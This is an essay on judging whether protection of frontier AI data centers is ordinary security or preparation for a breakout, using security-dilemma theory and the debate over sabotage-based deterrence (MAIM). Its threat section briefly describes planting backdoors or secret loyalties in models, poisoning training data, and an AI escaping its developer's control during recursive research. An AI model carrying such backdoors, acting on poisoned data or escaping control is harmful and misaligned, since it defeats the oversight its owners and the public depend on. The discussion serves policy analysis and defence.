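# Distinguishing defensive from breakout-oriented protection of AI facilities

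## AI facilities, the threats to them, and the fear of a breakout

An AI site is a data center, or a campus of several, where a company trains or runs frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. The site includes the computers and their supporting power supply, cooling and networks. Owners protect these sites against burglars, spies and saboteurs, and after a year of attacks on data centers in war zones, some owners also have reason to consider drones and missiles.

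A rival government that sees a fence, a private power station or a bunker being built at an AI facility has to judge whether it is ordinary security or preparation for a breakout. A breakout is a fast push for a decisive lead in AI, meant to succeed before anyone can stop it. Few people have written on how to tell the two apart, or on whether a state could design and declare its protection so that others interpret it correctly. Most of the evidence comes from related work in data center engineering, computer security, deterrence theory and the history of arms control.

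### What an AI site consists of

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, lists five components of a data center: computing hardware, storage, network, power and cooling. For protection, the list should also include the AI models inside the data center and the people who build and run it.

The chips are mostly graphics processors (GPUs) or similar designs that do many calculations at once. They have to sit close together to exchange data quickly. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, a standard NVIDIA rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat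 to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers. These have to stand outside to release hot air or vapor, and they are big enough to see in satellite images. Even if an owner buries the chips, some of the cooling equipment will still be on the surface.

Power largely decides where a site goes. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs roughly as much electricity as the city of Seattle, and Epoch AI put the cost of its construction and equipment at $32 billion. The plan was to start on natural gas burned at the site and add a grid connection as the campus grew. Diesel generators supply power when other sources fall short, and the plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238. Abilene's size is no longer exceptional. By mid-2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The record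 capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A few thousand construction workers from many firms build a site like Abilene, and vetting them all is hard. Later, technicians, security staff and suppliers also get access, as do researchers who log in remotely.

This equipment produces a file of model weights, the enormous quantity of numbers whose values are fixed in training. Anyone who copies the file has the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that weights run to terabytes. An engineer can memorize an algorithm but not terabytes of weights, so a thief has to move the file over the main network, the separate network that technicians use to manage the machines, or some hidden channel, and the defender can watch for that transfer.

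Different parts of an AI facility face different threats. Thieves want the weights, training data and research secrets, which they can copy, and sometimes the chips. A saboteur can target almost any part, since a doctored power supply, a corrupted dataset or a bribed engineer can each spoil months of work. Bombs and drones are effective against large, fixed, above-ground targets, such as the halls, coolers, transformers and power plant, but they do little to the weights if the owner keeps a copy elsewhere. So a state will attack the machinery to slow a rival down, or steal the files to catch up.

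### The threats

The most ordinary threats are financially motivated crime, insiders and political violence. Insiders with physical access can damage network equipment, steal intellectual property or tamper with software and hardware, according to *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026). The report also cites a survey in which 61% of professionals called physical security a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. The Soufan Center (2025) found that online threats to physically sabotage AI data centers had multiplied over the previous year. They came from people with ethical, environmental, economic and religious grievances.

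Theft by states is harder to prevent because the thief has more time, money and skill. Faisal, drawing on the Financial Times, reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) that reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale for protecting weights, which is good enough against criminal gangs but not government hackers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI based on more than 100 interviews, calls it almost certain that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American lab, but much of its evidence is anonymous, so the claim is hard to check. Some methods of theft don't require access to the network. In a side-channel attack, the spy measures a chip's sound, power draw or electromagnetic emissions to infer what it is computing.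 Lee describes one, TPUXtract, that recovers a model's parameters from leaks in Google's AI chips.

Protecting the site also does not prevent distillation, in which a developer gains capabilities by training its own model on the answers of someone else's. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models this way, through ordinary customer interfaces, cloud providers and resellers.

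Covert sabotage is damage whose perpetrator stays hidden, or that the victim does not recognize as an attack. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's abilities, efficiency or reliability from attacks that plant a backdoor (hidden behavior that a trigger sets off) or a secret loyalty to someone other than the model's owner. It rates states as the most likely attackers and the risk of getting caught as the main thing that restrains them. Some attacks require no break-in, since anyone can post poisoned text on the internet and hope that a developer collects it for training.

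Attackers can also tamper with hardware before it reaches the facility. IAPS mentions cables, cooling and power systems. Harris and Harris single out the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and voltage and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of these chips. Harris and Harris report that no screening of delivered equipment is adequate against an attacker who controls much of the supply chain.

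Data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have all come under armed strike, meaning attack by drones, missiles or bombs, as Hall reports in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026). In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet conglomerate, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

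In practice there is no sharp line between sabotage and a military strike. In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured an AI data center worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators, one of whom judged that a strike on one key component would cost under $20,000. Harris and Harris withheld the method. The site's head of security told them repairs would take a year, or six months at least. Many critical parts are on back-order for years. Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap fittings would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Whether such an operation counts as sabotage or an act of war would depend mostly on whether anyone could prove who did it, so they want protection that makes attacks attributable even where it cannot prevent them.

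*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay by IAPS researcher Delaney, ranks what a rival might do to an AI project from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs; deniable sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables; assassination of researchers; conventional missile strikes; and nuclear weapons, including a detonation high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across a continent. Delaney expects likelihood to fall steeply as severity rises. A protective measure that blocks the mild options leaves a determined rival with the severe ones.

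### What a breakout is, and why a rival might fear one

Writers use "breakout" in slightly different ways. Delaney applies it to a secret attempt to reach superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain, while other states hold back. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, applies it to a secret advance by one party during the pause. In both uses, one state gets far enough ahead, soon enough, that the others can no longer respond. Secrecy helps but is not essential, because a state could also race ahead openly if it were confident that nobody could interrupt it. Protecting its AI facilities could give it that confidence.

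Delaney sets out the reasoning behind this fear. Once AI systems do most AI research, each advance may speed up the next, and a small lead may become a large one in months. The leader could then disrupt its rivals' AI work and go on to build an economic, industrial and military advantage they cannot match. It could promise not to, but by then the usual pressures that make states keep promises would have lost their force, so the promise is worth little when a rival most needs it. The rival would not gain if the leader lost control of its own system either, since the escaped AI would threaten both governments.

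The rival fears losing the time it would need to respond to a breakout. Gan illustrates this with an example based on assumed inputs, in which a country six months behind the leader cheats on a pause. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it starts at once. If it starts two years into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months because it has kept adding chips, so the other side has less time to notice and respond.

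A state can act on this fear whether or not the danger is real. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the race to the expectation that whoever gets there first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It is less clear how widely governments share that expectation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr interprets reporting on Chinese officials as showing that they see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. This estimate is a personal judgment about a future in which AI looks more powerful to Beijing than it does now.

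### Which measures block which threats

Three types of protection match the main things a state attacker might do. Theft protection stops people from taking weights, chips or secrets. Sabotage protection stops covert damage to hardware, software, data or training runs. Strike protection helps a site survive missiles, drones or bombs. Hardening means strengthening a site against sabotage or strikes by a state. These categories describe purposes, but an owner buys equipment and staff, so the table sets seven common measures against the four threats. Its entries are inferences from how the measures work and from the attacks described in the sources above.

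| Measure | Criminals and insiders | State theft | Covert sabotage | Armed strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and vetting | Strong | Partial: a state can recruit or coerce staff | Partial: doctored parts come with normal deliveries | Weak: stops a raid on foot, nothing from the air |
| Access control (badges, locks, limits on who reaches which system) | Strong against outsiders; limits what one insider can take | Partial | Partial | None |
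| Air gap (physical separation from the internet and other outside networks) | Strong against remote hackers, weak against insiders | Strong against remote copying; insiders and side channels remain | Strong against remote tampering; doctored parts and data still get in | None |
| On-site power | Partial: cutting a grid line no longer stops the site | None | Partial: same benefit, but the plant is a new target | Partial: survives attacks on the grid, not on the plant |
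| Burial | Partial: fewer entrances | Weak: earth damps some emissions | Partial: fewer entrances | Strong for the chips; coolers stay exposed |
| Dispersal over several sites | None: more doors to guard | Negative: more copies and more links to tap | Partial: other sites carry on | Partial: the attacker must hit them all |
| Air defense | Weak: stops small drones | None | Partial: stops deniable drone attacks | Partial: depends on the number and type of weapons |

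Hardly any measure in the table serves only one purpose. The air gap is the clearest case. An owner who installs one to keep Chinese or Russian hackers away from the weights also removes a rival's mildest means of interfering with a training run and much of its view of what the site is training, even if the owner intended neither effect. On-site power has an obvious commercial motive, since gas turbines can deliver electricity before a grid connection is ready, but it also keeps the campus running if someone attacks the grid.

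Burial and air defense look like stronger evidence of a dash, because they mainly protect against the threat in the last column. The owner of a site with a bunker and missile batteries expects an attack by a state. But the owner may expect one, as Yandex should have, because the site is in a country at war. A lightly protected site could also host a dash if its owner thought rivals were unwilling or unable to attack it.

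Part of the problem is that owners and rivals judge the same measures differently. The owner asks which attackers a measure keeps out, while the rival, as one of those attackers, asks which of its own options the measure removes and how much warning it will have left. A guard force meant only to catch thieves can look to the rival like one layer of a shield. This raises the question of whether, and for which measures, a rival could infer the owner's purpose from a measure's design, its combination with others, or a declaration that outsiders can check.

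Writers on AI strategy disagree about how protecting AI facilities affects rivalry between states. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for states to deter rivals' bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, see shielding AI sites from rival states as itself a threat. Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller argue that AI infrastructure able to survive an attack gives no one a reason to strike first, making war less likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a middle position that would separate protection against theft from hardening against attack. Security would be tight enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but loose enough for states to monitor each other's projects and, if necessary, disrupt them.

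## The security dilemma and how defensive measures are told from offensive ones

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1950s over whether a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbors. They wrote about forts, warships and missiles, so applying their ideas to AI sites takes some inference. But they explained in detail when a rival can infer a peaceful purpose from what a state builds, and why it often can't.

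### The dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them must worry that another will attack or dominate them. When one gathers power to protect itself, the others feel less secure and do the same. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, the competition continues, even if none of them wants conquest. Herz saw the atomic standoff of 1950 as an extreme case of a problem as old as human society.

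Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such a harmless way to protect themselves. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies. German leaders knew that Britain could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel, whatever it had built its ships for.

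How much a state fears others depends on what it would lose by wrongly trusting them. Jervis illustrates this with the Stag Hunt, a standard puzzle in game theory. Each hunter would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who stays at his post while another runs after a rabbit goes hungry. A starving hunter may therefore chase the rabbit even if he mostly trusts his companions. In the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the country could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. The fear of an AI breakout follows the same reasoning as the supporters' argument.

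Jervis adds a warning that is relevant to protected AI sites. A state that is hard to hurt can worry less about its neighbors, which helps everyone. But if it is hard to hurt because it is much stronger than other states, it can exploit them safely, and they will arm in response. He thought the best arrangement was one in which a state could survive being cheated but would still suffer badly if cooperation broke down for good.

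### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis then identified two variables that make the dilemma mild or severe. One is the offense-defense balance, which is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to defend one's own. The other is distinguishability, which is how well observers can tell weapons and policies that protect a state from those that let it attack.

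The offense-defense balance involves two questions. The first is how much a defender has to spend to offset each extra dollar that an attacker spends. If the answer is well under a dollar, arms races tend to die out, because each side can restore its security with a smaller increase than the one that provoked it. The second is whether, with the forces already in place, it is better to strike first or to absorb an attack. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

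Leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance matter as much as the actual balance. Before 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that favored the attacker, so they armed heavily, recruited allies in advance and felt strong pressure to move first. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

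An advantage for the defense only eases the dilemma. Jervis thought that being able to tell defensive measures from offensive ones nearly abolishes it, because a state whose protective measures give it no means of attack can make itself more secure without making others less secure. States content with what they have can then recognize one another. They also get warning, since an aggressor has to build offensive weapons before using them, which usually takes a while and is hard to hide. And they can agree to ban the weapons that mostly help attackers.

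Combining the two variables gives Jervis four possible worlds. He describes each with a historical or nuclear example.

| Who has the advantage? | Can observers tell defense from offense? | What follows | Example from history | Nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No | Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors; crises easily become wars | Roughly, Europe before 1914 | Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles |
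| Defender | No | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be fairly secure at once | Most periods | Both sides rely on well-protected land missiles with one warhead each |
| Attacker | Yes | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; preparations for it give warning | None | Both sides rely on missile submarines that the other can hunt down |
| Defender | Yes | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons | Europe in the 1900s, if leaders had understood their weapons | Both sides rely on missile submarines that the other cannot find |

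Jervis lists Europe before the First World War twice because its leaders misjudged which side their weapons favored. He is not quite consistent about the case, since elsewhere in the article he says that for most of 1871 to 1914 nobody could have distinguished the forces best suited to holding territory from those best suited to taking it. If a careful scholar has trouble classifying a case 60 years later, a government judging a rival in the present will have more.

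Jervis first sorts individual weapons by mobility. Purely defensive weapons can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Examples are fixed forts, fixed guns, warning systems and nuclear mines that block an invasion route. Short-range aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles are ambiguous. Weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always offensive.

Governments also look at whether an innocent purpose explains what they see. A railway near a border alarms the neighbors more if it has no commercial value. Quantity can also be a clue. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defense, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack, and asked why it wanted more weapons.

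Nuclear deterrence reverses some of these judgments. When two states are safe because each can destroy the other's cities in retaliation, a state that shields its own cities takes away the other's protection. Jervis therefore classes city defenses as predominantly offensive, although they harm no one by themselves. He classes hardening missile sites as purely defensive, because it preserves a state's ability to retaliate without making a first strike easier. For the same reasons, some arms controllers opposed missile defenses around cities but favored them around missile fields.

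### From a visible difference to a costly signal

A state can buy defensive equipment to look peaceful while it prepares something else. Being able to tell defensive measures from offensive ones therefore helps only if a hostile state would find it too expensive to copy a peaceful one. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd developed this part of the argument.

Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, treats uncertainty about motives as an essential part of the security dilemma. What a state knows about its rival's motives at the start, and what it learns from the rival's behavior, affect how severe the dilemma is and whether the state should compete or cooperate. George Washington University (2012) summarizes his theory as distinguishing rivals that want only security from greedy ones that want to revise the status quo. The usual advice is to deter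 a greedy state with military advantages and displays of resolve, but this can make an insecure state more afraid, so Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, wants governments to work out which kind they face. One way for a state to show its own motives is to limit the forces it builds.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that such restraint is convincing only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain that Kydd expects this to hold because both kinds of state suffer equally if others exploit their restraint, but only the untrustworthy state also gives up a chance to exploit others. The untrustworthy state therefore always loses more by showing restraint.

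A government might leave an AI site without strike protection to convince rivals that it plans no breakout. This restraint reveals a defensive purpose only if a defensive state values reassuring its rivals more than protecting the site, and a state planning a breakout values the protection more. Otherwise, the defensive state will build the protection anyway, or the breakout state will leave its site exposed to disguise its plans.

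In an invented example, reassuring a rival is worth 10 to either kind of state. A defensive state loses 4 by going without strike protection, since it faces little danger of attack. A breakout state loses 30, since it expects rivals to try to stop its dash. Leaving the site exposed therefore gives the defensive state a net gain of 6, but it would give the breakout state a net loss of 20, so the breakout state builds a bunker. A rival that sees an exposed site can conclude that the owner plans no dash.

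Now suppose a third country with drones threatens the defensive state, so that its loss from exposure rises from 4 to 20. Going without protection would leave it 10 worse off than building a bunker, so it builds one too. If the third country threatens the breakout state equally, that state's loss from exposure rises to 46 and it still builds. The rival sees a bunker in either case and learns nothing from it, although the defensive state's intentions toward the rival have not changed.

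| Invented case | Defensive state | Breakout state | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little outside danger | Exposure costs 4, reassurance worth 10: leaves the site exposed | Exposure costs 30, reassurance worth 10: builds | An exposed site means no dash |
| Third country threatens the site | Exposure costs 20, reassurance worth 10: builds | Exposure costs 46, reassurance worth 10: builds | Nothing |
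| Little outside danger, but the disguise is worth more | Exposure costs 4, reassurance worth 10 if believed: would leave the site exposed | Exposure costs 30, disguise worth 35: leaves the site exposed | Nothing |
| Third country threatens, and the state exposes only two of its five sites | Exposure costs 8, reassurance worth 10: leaves two exposed | Exposure costs about 18, reassurance worth 10: builds at all five | Two exposed sites mean no dash |

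The case in which the disguise is worth 35 matters for AI because a state planning a breakout has an unusually strong reason to seem harmless. If its rivals relax for long enough, it may win outright, and that could justify accepting a good deal of exposure.

In the last case, the state makes a smaller gesture. Kydd argues that however little two states trust each other at first, they can always find stakes high enough to deter a hostile state and low enough for a peaceful one to accept. They build trust there before moving on to larger matters. In the example, exposing between 22% and 50% of the sites would distinguish the two kinds of state. This optimistically assumes that the costs shrink in proportion to the share of sites exposed and that a partial gesture reassures the rival as much as a full one.

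Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played a two-round game in random pairs. Some players earned most when both cooperated, as a peaceful state would, and others earned most by betraying a cooperator. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was peaceful (one in three, one in two or two in three). The first round was worth between one-fifth and twice as much as the second.

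Peaceful pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd expected. Cooperation was stronger evidence that a player was peaceful when it was riskier. Peaceful players made less than 60% of cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But when the chance of meeting a peaceful partner was one in three, peaceful pairs still ended up in conflict 60 to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes. Kydd's model implies that initial mistrust should matter less than this.

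Students playing for about a dollar a round are a weak guide to what governments would do. Still, the experiment gave the signal favorable conditions, because players knew the odds and payoffs and saw each other's moves perfectly. A government watching a foreign AI site could not count on any of these conditions.

### The dispute over offense-defense theory

Critics have attacked both parts of this argument, the sorting of weapons and the signaling of intentions. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Among later political scientists, Jack Levy objected that writers define the offense-defense balance in too many ways for it to be useful, and Keir Lieber argued that attackers and defenders can both make good use of most major weapons. Mearsheimer (2011),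 in *Realists as Idealists*, also rejects the balance as a useful concept.

Jervis himself offers several examples that support the critics. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles covering the battlefield. Fortifications are his clearest case of a defensive weapon, yet Hitler built a line of them, as the French did, and his served an expansionist plan. Churchill reported that Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that once the forts on the western border were finished, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer enter Germany and would change their foreign policies.

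Jervis replies that some weapons are clearly offensive or defensive even though others are hard to classify. He quotes Sir John Simon, then British foreign secretary, who said that practical people could tell when something lay well to one side of the line, even if nobody could draw the line finely. Jervis would ask which use predominates, and whether each side would still need the weapon if the other had none. Tanks were useful for defense as well as attack in 1940, since a properly concentrated French tank force could have cut off the German advance. But France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, while Germany needed them regardless, because nothing else could break through the French lines.

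This answer works for tanks but not for Hitler's forts. The forts were defensive by any test of what they could do, but they were a threat because they freed Germany to act elsewhere. An observer could have recognized that threat only by knowing something about the German government.

Intentions can also change, as Jervis concedes, and even a government that sincerely wants peace cannot bind its successors. But he argues that military forces change more slowly than intentions. If a state has only defensive forces, a later and more aggressive government will first have to acquire offensive ones, which gives its neighbors time to prepare. The physical difference between the weapons therefore matters even when states don't trust each other's promises, provided the conversion is slow and visible.

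Mearsheimer denies that states can meaningfully signal their intentions to each other. The usual argument for this view, which Yoder and Haynes call the "Goldilocks problem", is that peaceful states find restraint too risky when they feel threatened, while hostile states will fake it when they feel safe, so it isn't credible then. Kydd argues that there are always intermediate stakes at which peaceful states will show restraint and hostile states won't. If so, a rational state cannot simply assume the worst, because it would be ignoring information. Yoder and Haynes accept Kydd's logic, but think their results leave room for the pessimists to be right about how people actually behave.

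Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if observers can tell offense from defense and neither has the advantage. He points out that in the world Jervis considered safest, where defense has the advantage and looks different from offense, every state adopts defensive equipment whatever its motives. Observers therefore learn little about a state's motives from its equipment, and a state would have to make large concessions to stand out.

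Montgomery's argument applies to AI sites. Any competent owner will have guards and access controls, so a rival learns almost nothing about the owner's intentions from seeing them. Montgomery is judging whether states can learn each other's intentions, while Jervis is judging how safe they are from attack. Jervis's safest world could be quite peaceful even if no state in it knew another's intentions, because attacks would fail.

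Mearsheimer also objects to Glaser's argument even granting its premises. Glaser tells states how they ought to behave and admits that they have often behaved recklessly. The first state to take his advice would therefore have reckless neighbors, and might be safest if it became much stronger than they were. It might even have reason to consider preventive war. Its neighbors would then feel more threatened and respond more aggressively. A government that leaves its AI sites exposed to reassure a rival runs a similar risk, since the rival may misjudge the gesture or strike anyway.

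The dispute is still open. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and almost invariably respond by competing, which leaves little for Jervis's variables to explain. If Rosato is right, careful design of AI sites will change few governments' minds, whereas if Jervis is right it might change some, depending on the technology. The historical evidence comes from a few much-debated cases. Kydd and Montgomery both examine Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War, and Montgomery also examines Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and the Anglo-German naval race. None of these cases involved protecting a technology that might give its owner a decisive lead.

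### From weapons to buildings

Jervis's basic test of an offensive weapon is whether it can enter someone else's territory. By that test, almost everything that protects an AI site is defensive, even a deep bunker. Protection must instead be judged by what it allows the owner to do later. It is offensive if it helps the owner complete a breakout that rivals could otherwise have interrupted. Jervis reasons the same way about city defenses, which threaten a rival only through what the sheltered state could do next.

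Governments have occasionally agreed on which structures are threatening in this sense. In the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. American ships could have used a fortified Philippines as a secure base for cutting Japan's supply routes. The United States refused any limits on Hawaii, arguing that the works there posed no threat to Japan. The bargain was possible because both governments could see from a map what a fleet based in each place could reach. Governments can infer far less about an AI site's purpose from its location, because the owner can send a finished model anywhere.

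Whether protection is defensive may depend on what is being protected. A hardened vault holding a copy of existing model weights resembles a hardened missile silo, because it lets a state recover from an attack without giving it new capabilities. A hardened cluster of chips that can keep training better models while rivals watch is closer to a missile defense system for cities. The comparison is loose, and outsiders would struggle to apply it, since the same chips can serve customers one month and train a new model the next. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine this problem for technologies with both civilian and military uses.

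Jervis's reply about changing intentions relies on warning time, since an army that lacks tanks needs time to build them and its neighbors can watch. The reply is much weaker for AI computers, because a government that already has a large AI site may need no new construction to begin a dash. It holds up better for the site's protection. Digging a bunker takes a long time and moves a lot of earth, so a rival could notice the hardening before the dash, even if it could not see what the chips were doing. How much this should worry the rival depends on how much more often states planning a breakout build such protection than defensive states do.

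A state that uses restraint as a signal would therefore do best to go without protection that it cannot add quickly. A large computing hall built above ground cannot be buried in a week, so it stays exposed even if the government changes. Mobile air defense batteries can arrive by road in days, so their absence would reassure a rival much less.

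## The view that shielding AI sites from rivals is itself a threat

The case against hardening comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered the paper's critics and added a claim about what hardening reveals.

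### Why exposure might keep the peace

Hendrycks and Khoja start from a fear that Delaney also describes, that if one state alone had superintelligence, its rivals could not rely on its promises. They add that such a state might learn to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. They see the greatest danger in what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. This would alarm even the developer's allies, because the developer might lose control of the result.

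The next step in the argument is that rivals can disrupt a lab's AI development. Large AI sites are hard to bury, and security at most labs is lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that fixing all these weaknesses would take so much time and effort that a lab would fall behind its competitors.

Hendrycks and colleagues infer that this exposure restrains everyone. A government that expects rivals to wreck a dash has little reason to start one. It can tolerate rivals' ordinary AI work because it could still interrupt a dash if they began one. Once a site is hardened beyond rivals' reach, its owner could start a dash whenever it liked, so rivals might feel they had to attack before the protection was finished.

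Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They expect states to threaten sabotage anyway, and say their proposals are meant to make the threats less dangerous. When the RAND critics called such threats unilateral and coercive, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that bidding for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a state disrupting such a bid is defending itself.

### The escalation ladder

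Their main proposal is an escalation ladder, a series of responses from mild to severe that governments would explain to each other in advance. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

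Each step gives the other government a chance to back down. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that each step also lets the attacker find out what works.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry about protection that stops sabotage but not missile attack. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. By this reasoning, a buried site with mediocre network security would be less destabilizing than an ordinary-looking building that no hacker or bribed technician could get into, even though the buried site is the one a satellite would notice.

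Some of the advice that follows from MAIM conflicts with normal site security. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should favor remote data centers, away from critical infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to lead to war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and that governments could deliberately increase both abilities.

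### Missile defenses and the proposed understanding

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reach formal understandings not to fortify their AI projects, and they take their precedent from the Cold War. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union missile defenses in only two places each, around the capital and one field of land-based missiles. In 1974 they cut this to one place each. This left nearly all their cities exposed, in keeping with Jervis's view that city defenses threaten the other side. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying AI facilities would be so slow and expensive that few states would give up much by agreeing not to.

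A reader who defended the paper in the comments on a critical essay went further, suggesting that states that prefer mutual exposure might agree to keep their computing power centralized and refrain from some kinds of hardening. The reader added that one state could impose part of this alone by threatening to sabotage any rival that tried to build a large underground data center. The rival would then be in most danger before the bunker could protect anything.

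Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, and both protected the weapons they would retaliate with. Under MAIM, each side instead stands ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They describe the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid and say that MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force.

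This reply also weakens the comparison with the ABM Treaty. The treaty shows that two hostile governments can agree to remain exposed, but it offers little evidence about whether exposure would be stable between states that are each prepared to attack first. It also covered a narrow class of weapons, whereas an agreement not to fortify AI sites would restrict measures that owners want for protection against thieves and terrorists. When the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, it cited the danger of missiles from terrorists and "rogue states", not from Russia. An understanding between Washington and Beijing about AI sites could fail in the same way if a third country began attacking data centers.

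### Could sabotage stop a dash?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether the threat was credible. Mazarr later argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. The RAND critics also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, since a government loses much the same thing by halting its own program as by having it sabotaged.

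MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from the general theory of deterrence, using seven conditions for deterrence. The forbidden act must be impossible without crossing a red line, which others must be able to state clearly and monitor. The threatened state must believe that its rival is able and willing to act. It must also respond to costs and benefits, and the threatened cost must outweigh the gain.

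One weak point in this view is rivals' ability to sabotage an AI program. Developers track training closely and can go back to the last good copy if someone corrupts a run. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept advancing, but more slowly, though he concedes that the sample is small. If sabotage can only delay a program, a state that believes world dominance is at stake may accept the delay. To deter such a state, rivals would have to threaten targets outside AI, which is much more dangerous.

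Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every program. Sabotage aimed at the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, would push a rival toward safer ones. A rival that wanted to continue would have to divert money from research to protection.

Evidence about the sites supports both sides. The cheap attack that Harris and Harris describe suggests that a single site is easy to disable, but a saboteur would have to know which of the many large sites mattered.

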